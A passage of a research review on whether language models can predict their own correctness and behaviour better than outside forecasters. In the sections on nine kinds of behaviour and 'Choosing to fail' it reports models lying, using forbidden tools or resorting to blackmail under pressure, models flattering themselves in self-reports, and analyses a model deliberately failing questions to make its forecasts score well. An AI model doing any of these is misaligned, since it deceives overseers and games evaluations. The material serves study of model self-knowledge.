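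The yes-or-no format limits what Moran and Whiting can conclude. Forecaster B gives 90% to half of the questions and 50% to the rest. If it had to answer yes or no, and said yes whenever it rated success at least as likely as failure, it would say yes to all 1,000. Its resolution would fall from 0.04 to zero, though it would know as much as before. Asking 20 times helps only if the replies vary. Moran and Whiting chose the format because models from different companies use numerical scales differently, which is a sensible reason when comparing models. The general-knowledge questions may also exaggerate the agreement, because they came from a reading test with the passages removed. Some are probably unclear without the passages, and every model could detect that.

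The study is therefore good evidence that models' yes-or-no answers show little individual self-knowledge, but weaker evidence that the models have none.

### Solving the problem while being asked

MathBench seemed to be an exception. The average relationship between differences in confidence and differences in success was 0.072, about twice the value for general knowledge, and it persisted among pairs of models with similar accuracy.

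To explain this, Moran and Whiting divided the models into those with special training in step-by-step reasoning and those without. The median relationship was 0.129 in pairs with one of each, but it wasn't statistically significant in pairs of the same kind. They attributed the difference to the reasoning models' habit of solving problems before replying.

To count these cases, they wrote a program that flags a reply with at least three of five signs of a solution: phrases such as "therefore", mathematical notation, words such as "substitute", numbered steps and a length of more than 120 words. They had no labelled examples to test it on, so they adjusted it by reading samples until its classifications seemed reasonable. The difference between the two kinds of model was large enough that a few mistakes wouldn't matter.

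A forecast made this way can still be useful, though it may take as much computation as answering the question. But a student who works through an exam question before saying she can do it hasn't shown that she could tell beforehand.

It is less clear why two reasoning models showed no relationship. If each had worked through the problem, its confidence should reflect how its attempt went, so the more confident model should still do better. Perhaps the models succeed on mostly the same problems, or say yes to nearly all of them, leaving little difference to detect.

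Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero so that models couldn't solve the tasks first. Ackerman ran a version of the Delegate Game in which the model wrote only its decision, and some models still succeeded.

### Models trained to predict each other

The strongest reference for a trained self-prediction is the prediction of another model of about the same size, given the same training. *Generalized Correctness Models* compares Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, each trained to predict its own success on MMLU exam questions and, separately, the other's. The two models have the same number of layers and the same layer width, so the training method should suit both about equally well.

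With the answers hidden, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The researchers take this as a sign that Llama has no special information about itself. But Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a forecaster that always said "right" would have been about as accurate as either of them. As with Finley's tornadoes, accuracy is the wrong measure here. The AUROCs are more informative:

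| Predictor | Llama's success, answer hidden | Qwen's success, answer hidden | Llama's success, answer shown | Qwen's success, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Qwen's large lead in judging Llama's answers nearly vanishes when the answers are hidden.

Because each model also predicted the other, the formula for a crossed design gives the average bonus for predicting oneself. With the answers hidden, it is

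½ × (0.747 + 0.763 − 0.732 − 0.753) = 0.0125

The same calculation gives 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models, and 0.013 for Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 experiment with two models. All four differences are positive, which is suggestive, but they are about as large as the noise. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC for predicting itself is reported twice, as 0.719 and 0.730, apparently from separate training runs, and those two values differ by 0.011.

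Training might remove whatever access a model had to itself, so another test had five untrained models predict their own correctness and each other's. On average, a model's AUROC was 0.009 lower for itself than for the others. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models, but it predicted itself less well than it predicted the other four.

In these experiments, a model's self-predictions beat a strong reference model's forecasts by around 0.01 in AUROC, if at all. The experiments don't test whether self-predictions add information to the reference model's forecasts, because the researchers didn't combine the two.

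The study's other main result is that one predictor trained on many models' records can beat the models' own confidence. The predictor was Qwen3-8B, trained on the graded answers of eight models. Given a question, Llama3-70B's name and its answer, it predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama3-70B's own untrained judgement of its answers.

That gap makes self-prediction look worse than it is, because Llama had no training for the task and was an unusually poor judge of its own answers. Qwen3-32B, a newer model, scored 0.861 when judging its own answers, also without training. The general predictor scored only slightly higher on the same answers, at 0.877, although it had never seen Qwen3-32B's record. All of these predictors saw the finished answer, so the comparisons tested knowledge of the subject as much as knowledge of the model.

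A more even comparison is between the general predictor and the same base model, Qwen3-8B, trained only to predict itself. The general predictor scored 0.867 against 0.835, though it had learned from about eight times as many examples. With the answers hidden, training on all eight records still improved accuracy by about two percentage points over training on the target's alone. Other models' successes evidently help predict a model's own, which fits with Moran and Whiting's shared scale of difficulty. The target's identity mattered little, since removing its name lowered the predictor's AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847 when the predictor saw just the option the target had chosen.

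### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues designed their test on disputed questions to find self-knowledge that comparisons like these could miss. They tested three target models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on three factual question sets and two mathematical ones. The references were strong because the outside probes used the activations of similarly sized models and were trained on the target's record.

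On the full sets, a model's own probe had no consistent advantage over outside probes. On factual questions, only Gemma's own probe beat the best outside probe, and Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' correctness. On mathematics, outside probes did as well as each of the three models' own probes.

They then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the target's own probe now did better in all nine combinations of model and question set, by about 5%. It still had no advantage on mathematics.

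The 5% appears to be a skill score with the best outside probe as the reference, meaning the share of the remaining room for improvement. The difference in AUROC is smaller. A later run added the larger Qwen-3-32B to the outside models. Averaged over the models' layers, the AUROC differences in that run were between 0.015 and 0.034 for the three original targets, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. Using each probe's best layer instead gave differences of 0.030 to 0.081.

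An example shows how much choosing questions by their outcomes can exaggerate these differences. Suppose again that the target and a second model each get 600 of 1,000 questions right, and that they are both right or both wrong on 800 of them. Then there are 100 questions that only the target gets right and 100 that only the second model gets right. Each model has a signal that appears on 80% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. The signal is related to the other model's success only through its own model's success. The table shows how well each signal predicts the target's success.

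| Signal | AUROC on all questions | AUROC on disputed questions |
|---|---|---|
| The target's | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The second model's | 0.65 | 0.25 |

On all questions, the difference is only 0.10. On the disputed ones, it grows to 0.50, half because the target's signal predicts correctness better than chance and half because the second model's signal predicts it worse than chance.

The outside probe therefore has a handicap. In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues answer a related objection, that disputed questions are harder and might disrupt the probes. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes lost much more performance. This reasonably answers the objection about difficulty, but it doesn't address the handicap from selection, which would also make the outside probes lose more.

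The published differences imply that, in the run with Qwen-3-32B, the best outside probes had AUROCs of about 0.48 to 0.56 on the disputed factual questions, and the targets' own probes had about 0.50 to 0.57. The outside probes were rarely much worse than guessing, so the handicap of signals that point the wrong way probably doesn't explain most of the advantage of the targets' own probes. But the targets' own probes were also barely better than guessing. Llama's own probe had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.50 on TriviaQA, so its lead of 0.018 there is poor evidence that Llama's activations reveal what Llama in particular knows.

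Even so, the factual result is hard to dismiss. If every model's activations held only information about the question, and held it equally well, the target's own probe should have no advantage on disputed questions. One model representing questions better than the rest wouldn't explain why all three targets had an advantage. The advantage was also close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model, where one would expect it if it came from retrieving facts from memory.

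Much of what the probes detect seems to be the target's familiarity with the subject. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, such as people and places, and trained new probes on the target's activations for that list. On the factual sets, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. On a set of school arithmetic problems they kept none, because the difficulty lies in the steps rather than the subject. This may also explain why outside probes do so well on mathematics, since any model can pick up the number of steps from the problem itself.

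Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing method would avoid the selection problem by comparing a probe on the second model's activations with a probe on both models' activations, using all the questions. Ashuach and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Stated confidence against activations

| Study | Signal | Reference | Claim tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Stated probability | Chance | Beating | Most models win |
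| *LLMs Encode Their Failures* | Probe before answering | Length, TF-IDF, human difficulty | Beating | The probe usually wins |
| Ackerman | Choice to answer or delegate | Topic and surface features | Adding | Removes up to about 9% of the remaining error, often much less |
| Moran and Whiting | Stated yes or no, asked 20 times | Pooled confidence of all the models | Beating | The pool wins in six of seven rows |
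| Moran and Whiting | Difference between two models' yes or no | Difficulty that both models recognize | Close to adding | Almost nothing, except where models solve the problem first |
| *Generalized Correctness Models* | Trained forecast from the question | Similar model with the same training | Beating | An AUROC advantage of about 0.01 or none |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Probe, all questions | Probes on other models' activations | Beating | No consistent advantage |
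| Ashuach and colleagues | Probe, disputed questions | Probes on other models' activations | Beating | About 5% on factual questions, none on mathematics |

On mathematics, neither stated confidence nor internal activations show a model-specific advantage in predicting correctness when models that solved the problem before replying are excluded.

The studies disagree about factual questions. Moran and Whiting found nothing specific to the individual model in what models of similar accuracy said about general knowledge, while Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage in the activations. This may be because models hold information about their own memories that doesn't reach their replies. Xi and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their probe had much higher resolution than the same models' stated confidence. So does Moran and Whiting's finding that a model's reasoning text could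 predict its success better than its yes-or-no answer could.

But the two studies differ in other ways that could explain the disagreement. Moran and Whiting tested large commercial models with no extra training and allowed them to answer only yes or no. Ashuach and colleagues tested much smaller models, trained their probes on thousands of graded answers and found the advantage only after selecting disputed questions. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, the researchers also trained the forecasts on many graded answers, but they scored them on all the questions, where Ashuach and colleagues' probes had no consistent advantage either. Separating these explanations would require taking both signals from the same model on the same factual questions and measuring how much each adds to a probe on another model's activations.

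## What the comparisons show about predicting behaviour

An outsider who knows the facts has an advantage in predicting whether Llama will answer a question correctly, because that depends partly on the facts. But which animal Llama adds to a list, or whether it approves a loan, depends only on Llama, so even a more capable outsider has no right answer to look up.

Models may also differ more in behaviour than in knowledge, because training pushes them all towards the same right answers but not towards the same arbitrary choices, such as which animal to pick. If models have access to themselves that outsiders lack, that access should be easier to detect when they predict their own behaviour.

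### Predicting one's own replies

In *Looking Inward*, first released in October 2024, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer hypothetical questions about themselves. For example, a model had to predict the second letter of its reply if it were asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If its actual reply was "Togo", the right prediction was "o". Models also had to predict whether they would continue a number sequence with an even number, and whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They made these predictions without written reasoning.

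The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour on six sets of prompts and tested it on six other sets. They then trained a different model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. The table shows how often two of the models predicted correctly.

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
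| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The formula for a crossed design gives an average bonus for predicting oneself of

½ × (48.5 + 49.4 − 31.8 − 36.6) ≈ 15 percentage points

The same calculation for correctness gave about 0.01 in AUROC. The units differ, but the effect for behaviour is clearly much larger. It wasn't large for every model, though. GPT-3.5's advantage over an outside model was only 0.8 points.

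After training, Llama could also predict how often it would give various replies, even though the training examples recorded only each model's most likely reply. On a test with animals, the average gap between its predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7. The gap was still 21.3 for an outside model given the same training.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies without any hypothetical questions. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized its past behaviour should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

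The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute its next word, "Fuji", and then pick out its second letter, "u". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this would be privileged access, but they don't think it is enough for introspection in a strong sense.

Simulation would also explain the failures. Models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, which depends on a long reply that the model can't work out in one step. In the paper's first version, *Looking Inward* (2024), models were also no better than outsiders at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers. The training also did not clearly improve their scores on a broader test of what models know about themselves and their situation.

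### Was the outside model a strong enough reference?

The outside model, GPT-4o, had the same training and is generally more capable than Llama. More data would not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

But GPT-4o was not much better than a forecaster that always guesses the most common reply. Binder and colleagues describe the untrained models as comparable to such a forecaster, and Llama predicted itself with 26.4% accuracy before training. GPT-4o's 31.8% is only about five points higher, so it had learned little about which prompts would get which replies.

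Llama may have predicted its behaviour by working out its own reply and reading off the letter. GPT-4o could have done the same with its own reply, but that would work only when the two models would reply in the same way, and the researchers chose models that behave differently. A model more like Llama would have been a stronger reference. The researchers also paired some of OpenAI's models with each other, and self-prediction was still more accurate, but they didn't measure how much the advantage depended on the models' similarity.

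*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared 21 open models of varying similarity, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. Each test item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences show which one it prefers and how strongly. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer. If a model's answers draw on its own preferences, they should fit its own probabilities better than another model's.

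A model's answers hardly matched its own probabilities, and the correlation between them was never above 0.25. Its answers fitted the probabilities of other models in the same family about equally well, and the fit to unrelated models was only 0.03 lower. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a passage, gave a similar result.

Song and colleagues also checked whether models had a self-advantage beyond what similarity would predict, and found none. This check is less informative than it seems, because even a model with perfect access to its own probabilities would show no such advantage. Suppose model A's answers matched its own probabilities exactly. Their correlation with model B's probabilities would then equal the correlation between A's and B's probabilities, which is how the researchers measured similarity. Similarity would fully explain how well A's answers fit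 every model's probabilities, including its own, leaving no extra advantage. The low correlations in the simpler comparison are better evidence that the models weren't consulting their own probabilities.

This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because these models weren't trained to predict themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an interpretation that fits both studies. On this reading, a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do because it has access to its own learned concepts, but this advantage doesn't show that it is aware of its own processing.

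### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with more realistic behaviour. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function for picking random numbers. Gemma misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the inputs "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. An AI investigator found thousands of such cases, mostly in real conversations, and tested which edits to the prompt changed the behaviour.

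In one comparison, a model had to say whether a particular edit would change what it had done. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and, separately, on questions about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In another comparison, two models trained to predict themselves came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation.

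The choice of cases may have favoured outsiders. Karvonen and colleagues removed behaviour that changed for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine becoming "Anna" instead of "Sarah" after a trivial rewording. If a model has private information about itself, that information might show in those cases. They report that their main conclusions held when they put such cases back. The task also differs from predicting a letter, because the model has to compare two replies that may be long, and Binder and colleagues' models had already failed on long replies.

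*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by contrast, reports evidence that a model's explanations help predict its behaviour. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Other models then predicted its judgement of a similar patient, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. This percentage is a skill score, and its reference forecast is the prediction made without the explanation. Explanations that a different model wrote for the same judgement helped less, even when that model was stronger.

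Similarity could explain this too. Two models can agree about one patient for different reasons, and each may simply describe how it would judge such a patient. Each model's explanation would then best match its own later judgements. Comparing explanations from models that agree on many patients would be a stricter test.

### Nine kinds of behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested whether models know their general tendencies. They used nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, which makes 12 entries. The nine evaluations measured how often a model:

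- answers exam questions correctly;
- gives up a correct answer when the user objects;
- picks an answer it believes is wrong because the exam awards more points for it;
- favours some applicants over others because of their age, sex or race;
- lies under pressure;
- uses a forbidden tool under pressure;
- breaks an airline's rules for a persistent customer;
- passes such a customer to a human;
- resorts to blackmail, leaks or letting someone die when its goals are under threat.

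Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of how often the model gives up correct answers, for example, each exam subject is a condition, so the model has one measured rate for law, another for physics and so on. The model predicts these rates, and its score is the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates.

Suppose a model gives in on 20% of law questions, 40% of history questions and 60% of physics questions. If it predicts 0%, 5% and 10%, the correlation is 1, although the predictions are 35 points too low on average. If it predicts 40% every time, it is right on average, but Blandfort and Pawar score it zero. Correlation therefore doesn't measure calibration. Like resolution, it measures how well the predictions distinguish between conditions. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in the rates that the predictions would explain after the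 best straight-line recalibration. Unlike resolution, correlation is negative when the predictions tend to fall as the rates rise.

It has one important limit. If the conditions are exam subjects, the correlation measures only resolution *between* topics, which a topic reader can have without knowing anything about the model's internal states. The score means little without a reference, and the study has several. These are the average correlations:

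| What the predictor sees | Whose behaviour the question is about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
| | The same model, with Claude Sonnet 4 predicting | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
| | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
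| | Other models, each predicting itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No question asked | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.04 is practically zero. Showing the model the exact items raises it to 0.24, or about 6% of the variance. But the same model does at least as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general", so the improvement seems to come from reading the items.

The 0.35 for other models' self-descriptions is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging several models' predictions cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's predictions at a time. With the items shown, its predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

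Models might also draw on their own tendencies when asked about others. There was a hint of this in the preliminary data, where models' predictions of a *named* other model's exam results fitted their own results slightly better (0.28) than the named model's (0.21). However, the self-advantage on exam questions nearly disappeared in the final test.

Larger models didn't clearly do better. On the four evaluations suited to this comparison, the correlation for self-descriptions was 0.02 higher for the most advanced models than for the smaller ones. The 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

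### How much there was to know

These results are more informative for some behaviours than for others, because the share of predictable variation that Blandfort and Pawar estimate to be specific to the model differs widely between behaviours. For example, if a model's rates have a correlation of 0.6 with the other models' average, and noise would limit a perfect forecast to a correlation of 0.8, the other models' behaviour accounts for (0.6/0.8)², or 56%, of the predictable variation, and the remaining 44% is specific to the model.

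The estimated share was only about 4% for exam success and 10% for picking wrong answers to earn points, so failing to find self-knowledge in those two cases is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The share was 62% for using forbidden tools, 69% for passing customers to a human, 76% for favouring some applicants over others and 97% for breaking the airline's rules.

The failures should be most informative where the share is high, but the two airline evaluations are weak tests because they had only seven conditions each and the models saw only the start of a long conversation. The test of how models treat applicants is better because it had 33 conditions and each item was a single question that the model saw in full. In that test, predictions about the model itself and about AI agents in general both had a correlation of 0.26.

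The estimates are upper limits on what a model could report, because it may have stable peculiarities that it cannot access. The estimates also depend on which other models are in the comparison.

Other models' measured behaviour was the best predictor in the study, at 0.53, but Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate these shares, not as a standard that self-predictions must beat. Because it requires running the test on many other models, it can capture patterns that nobody could predict from the items. A self-prediction could predict less well and still add information, as the "I know" signal did when combined with the topic reader.

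They therefore also measured how well self-predictions correlate with a model's behaviour after accounting for the other models' behaviour. The correlation was 0.04 when the model predicted from a description, which could easily be chance, and 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20) when it was shown the items. The second result is a real addition, but it would explain only about 1% of the remaining variance. It need not reflect self-knowledge either, since a model may notice something in the items that is missing from the other models' average.

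A follow-up with the six smaller models addressed this problem more directly. For each condition, the researchers subtracted the model's prediction about AI in general from its prediction about itself, then checked whether the difference matched how the model's behaviour differed from the average of the others. If the models had self-knowledge, one that was unusually stubborn about physics, for instance, should have predicted a lower rate for itself than for AI agents in general. In four versions of the test, the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

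### A flattering bias

Models predicted different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, and the differences were mostly in their own favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they were shown the items. On exam success, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves when they had only the description.

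This may be partly because models treat "would you?" as a question about policy. When the smaller models in the follow-up predicted their own behaviour from a description, 72% of their predictions were exactly 0%. The figure was 49% when the question was about AI agents in general and otherwise unchanged.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking a model about AI in general, rather than about itself, because this removes most of the bias. Given only a description, models underestimated their own rates by 19 points on average when asked about themselves, and by 7 points when asked about AI in general. But the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, was slightly larger for the general question, at 27 points compared with 25. When the behaviour was picking wrong answers to earn points, predictions about the model itself were 2 points too low on average, while those about AI in general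 were 31 points too high. Someone with a record of the model's behaviour could correct a steady bias in either kind of prediction.

### Training that changes the behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on the models' own records from a large set of yes-or-no questions, then tested how well each could predict its own bias towards saying yes. The training improved the predictions but also changed the behaviour. Before training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with its behaviour. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.95 with its old behaviour, which it had learned from, but only 0.85 with its new behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions had followed its changed behaviour in Binder and colleagues' check, but researchers can't assume that this will happen, so they need to repeat the behavioural test after training.

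A model can also become easier to predict because its behaviour becomes more typical. On the test of how models treat applicants, training raised the correlation between Gemma's self-description and its behaviour by 0.41. The forecast based on other models' average behaviour used no new information about Gemma, but its correlation also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical.

The researchers then repeated Binder and colleagues' training on properties of single replies. Llama's accuracy on new questions rose from 46% to 74%, and the other three models improved too. This confirms that models can learn the task, but the researchers didn't train outside models to see whether they could learn it as well. The skill didn't carry over to general tendencies. The correlation for Llama's self-descriptions rose from 0.18 to 0.19, and none of the four models improved by more than 0.07.

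The researchers tentatively suggest that a model computes its next word while reading a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the prediction, whereas the model doesn't compute its rate of giving in across hundreds of conversations while reading a single prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because training hardly helped even when models saw the exact items and predicted their behaviour on one item at a time. The researchers suggest that models already use what they compute about themselves when they read an item. But if that information were specific to each model, a model's predictions should have fitted its own behaviour much better than other models' behaviour, and before training the difference was only 0.02.

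## Whether skill beyond the reference is self-knowledge

A self-prediction that adds to a strong reference forecast must contain something the reference lacks. The argument's last premise is that this comes from the model's access to itself. But a model could pass the test without using that access, and could fail despite having it.

### Passing without self-knowledge

A model can pass the test by solving the problem before it forecasts, as Moran and Whiting's reasoning models did on mathematics. If it works out 347 × 86 and then replies "99%", it beats a reference forecaster that can't calculate, but anyone else who did the multiplication could have been just as confident.

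An experimenter can forbid written reasoning before the forecast, or let the reference forecaster read it. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) forbade it. They gave models ethical dilemmas with two options, recorded how often each model chose each option after reasoning, and then asked it to predict that choice without reasoning. A model could answer with the option it preferred at that moment, so they also recorded its choice when it had to decide at once. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its instant choices were, so it wasn't just reporting a quick decision.

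In Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the prompt, and the researchers suggest that this led to a broader analysis of the dilemma. A more thorough analysis could help a model predict the choice it would make after reasoning, without drawing on self-knowledge.

A target model can also beat the reference forecaster because it knows more about the question. Suppose a question asks who coaches a football club, and the answer key is a year old. The target has read that the club has since changed its coach, so it expects the grader to mark its answer wrong. The reference forecaster has read only older news and expects the answer to be marked right. A crossed design would reveal this, because the target's knowledge of football would give it the same advantage in forecasting other models' success.

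Singh and colleagues found a real case in which the input alone was enough to match a model's performance. Earlier researchers had sorted short descriptions of everyday actions into two groups according to a measurement of Llama-3.1-8B's activations. After seeing some labelled examples, Llama could often tell which group a new description belonged to, apparently by consulting its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same number of examples, using only the numbers that represent the input words before the model processes them in context, and the classifiers did at least as well as Llama.

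In another version of the task, the measurement came from a probe trained to detect wrongdoing. Singh and colleagues retrained the probe on shuffled labels, so that it measured something unrelated to the descriptions' meaning. Llama's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the larger group. The questions in a good test should therefore be about something that the input doesn't give away.

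### Choosing to fail

Unlike a weather forecaster, a model can make its forecast come true, because it can predict a wrong answer and then give one. Suppose the model in our running example uses an arbitrary rule to pick half of the questions in each topic, forecasts 0% for them and deliberately answers them wrongly. On the rest, it does its best and forecasts 80% for geography and 40% for sport. Its success rate falls from 60% to 30%. Its Brier score is 0 on the questions it deliberately gets wrong and 0.20 on the others, or 0.10 overall. A topic reader that has learned the new success rates, 40% for geography and 20% for sport, scores 0.20, so the model's skill score against it is 0.5.

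The model does know what it is going to do, but that doesn't show that it knows what it is able to do. If a woman says she will miss her train and then stays in bed, her correct prediction doesn't show that she knows how fast she can run.

The Brier score can even encourage this kind of behaviour. Let f(p) be the chance of success once the model has reported p. The expected penalty is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

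In ordinary forecasting, the report can't change the second term. Here it can, so the model can lower its penalty by making the outcome more predictable. Suppose the model tries harder after a confident forecast, so that its chance of success after reporting p is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only honest report is 60%, which makes the chance of success 60% and has an expected penalty of 0.24. Reporting 100% raises the chance of success only to 80%, so the report is false, but its expected penalty is lower, at 0.20.

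*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper score has cases like this. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly honest. The paper also gives an example with several honest reports. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If the AI published 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run would match the forecast. The expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so 10% and 90% score equally well, and better than 60%, although a run is unlikely after the first and likely after the second.

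Better scores can help. Oesterheld and colleagues constructed scores for yes-or-no forecasts that have limited influence on the outcome. These scores can make the forecaster's best report as close to honest as desired, but they proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposed scores that use audits to remove the incentive to manipulate the outcome.

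All this assumes that the forecaster tries to score well, which a model that hasn't been trained on its forecasts may not do. The reward that Damani and colleagues used in training also gives no credit for a deliberate failure. As a further precaution, experimenters can collect the answers first, in separate sessions, as Ackerman did, so that the forecast can't influence the answer. The model could still follow the same arbitrary rule in both sessions, but rewarding right answers would discourage this, and an unexplained drop in accuracy compared with other tests would be a warning sign.

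### Failing despite self-knowledge

Suppose a model was trained only on text written up to 1950 and always detects when a question concerns something that text doesn't cover. It correctly forecasts that it will fail a question about the 1972 Olympics, but so does anyone who knows the cutoff and notices the date. The model's forecasts add nothing to that person's, even though the model checks its own memory every time.

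Shared gaps in knowledge can also hide self-knowledge. If two models learned everything from the same encyclopedia, with the same volume missing, each model's signal would predict the other's failures perfectly, and there would be no disputed questions on which to test whether a model predicts its own failures better than the other model does.

An experimenter can avoid both problems by deciding at random what each model learns. For example, they could invent 1,000 facts about imaginary towns, then teach a random 500 to one copy of a model and the other 500 to a second copy. The questions give no clue about which copy knows the answer, so a reader can do no better than forecast 50% for each copy. A copy that detects what it has learned can forecast its own results much better. It might do this by recalling the answer first, but for a single memorized fact it is hard to say how detecting the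 knowledge would differ from recalling it.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used randomness in this way to study preferences. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The model learned only from choices and then had to report the weights. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

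An outsider couldn't guess random weights from the characters' names, but could work them out by regression from a record of the model's choices, as Atkinson and colleagues did. The model's reports might therefore add nothing to a reference forecaster with that record. To test whether the models used the same information for reporting as for choosing, the researchers scored how much each trained component contributed to each task, then compared the two sets of scores. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity averaged 0.34 for 32 models whose reports were accurate and 0.08 for 32 whose reports were not. Such internal evidence could reveal self-knowledge that a comparison with outsiders would miss.

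### A signal missing from the model's words

A model could also fail because its words leave out information that its activations contain. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for such information in models that forecast news events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads a question, such as which court will hold a rapper's first hearing, usually with five news articles. It reasons in writing, gives an answer and states how likely the answer is to be right. The researchers trained probes to estimate that likelihood from the activations of this model and two others.

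| Model | Stated confidence, AUROC | Probe, AUROC | Stated confidence, ECE | Probe, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did. The probe's only advantage was better calibration, and an outsider with past results could have corrected the model's calibration. The evidence for an unreported signal comes from the GLM models. Some of their replies revealed the answer or the confidence before the end of the reasoning, so the researchers repeated the comparison without those replies. The probe's advantage in AUROC was then 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval included zero.

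Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". They point out that a probe at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning began, already had an AUROC of about 0.76 for Eternis-Forecaster. But a probe that early may mostly be detecting features of the prompt. Eternis-Forecaster was right about 90% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and about 30% of the time when they didn't. If a tenth of the prompts mentioned it, which would fit the model's overall accuracy of 37%, knowing only which prompts those were would be enough to predict whether the model was right with an AUROC of about 0.62.

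The study doesn't compare the probes with a forecaster that reads only the prompt, so it shows that GLM-4.5-Air's activations contain information that its stated confidence leaves out, but not that this information is about the model itself. Making that comparison would mean training a language model on the same prompts and results, then measuring how much the activations add to its forecasts.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found another signal that a model did not report, this time after it had answered. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and let it revise them. When the model changed a wrong answer, a probe predicted whether the new one would be right with an AUROC of 0.614. A combination of the model's stated confidence and other outward signals did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.475.

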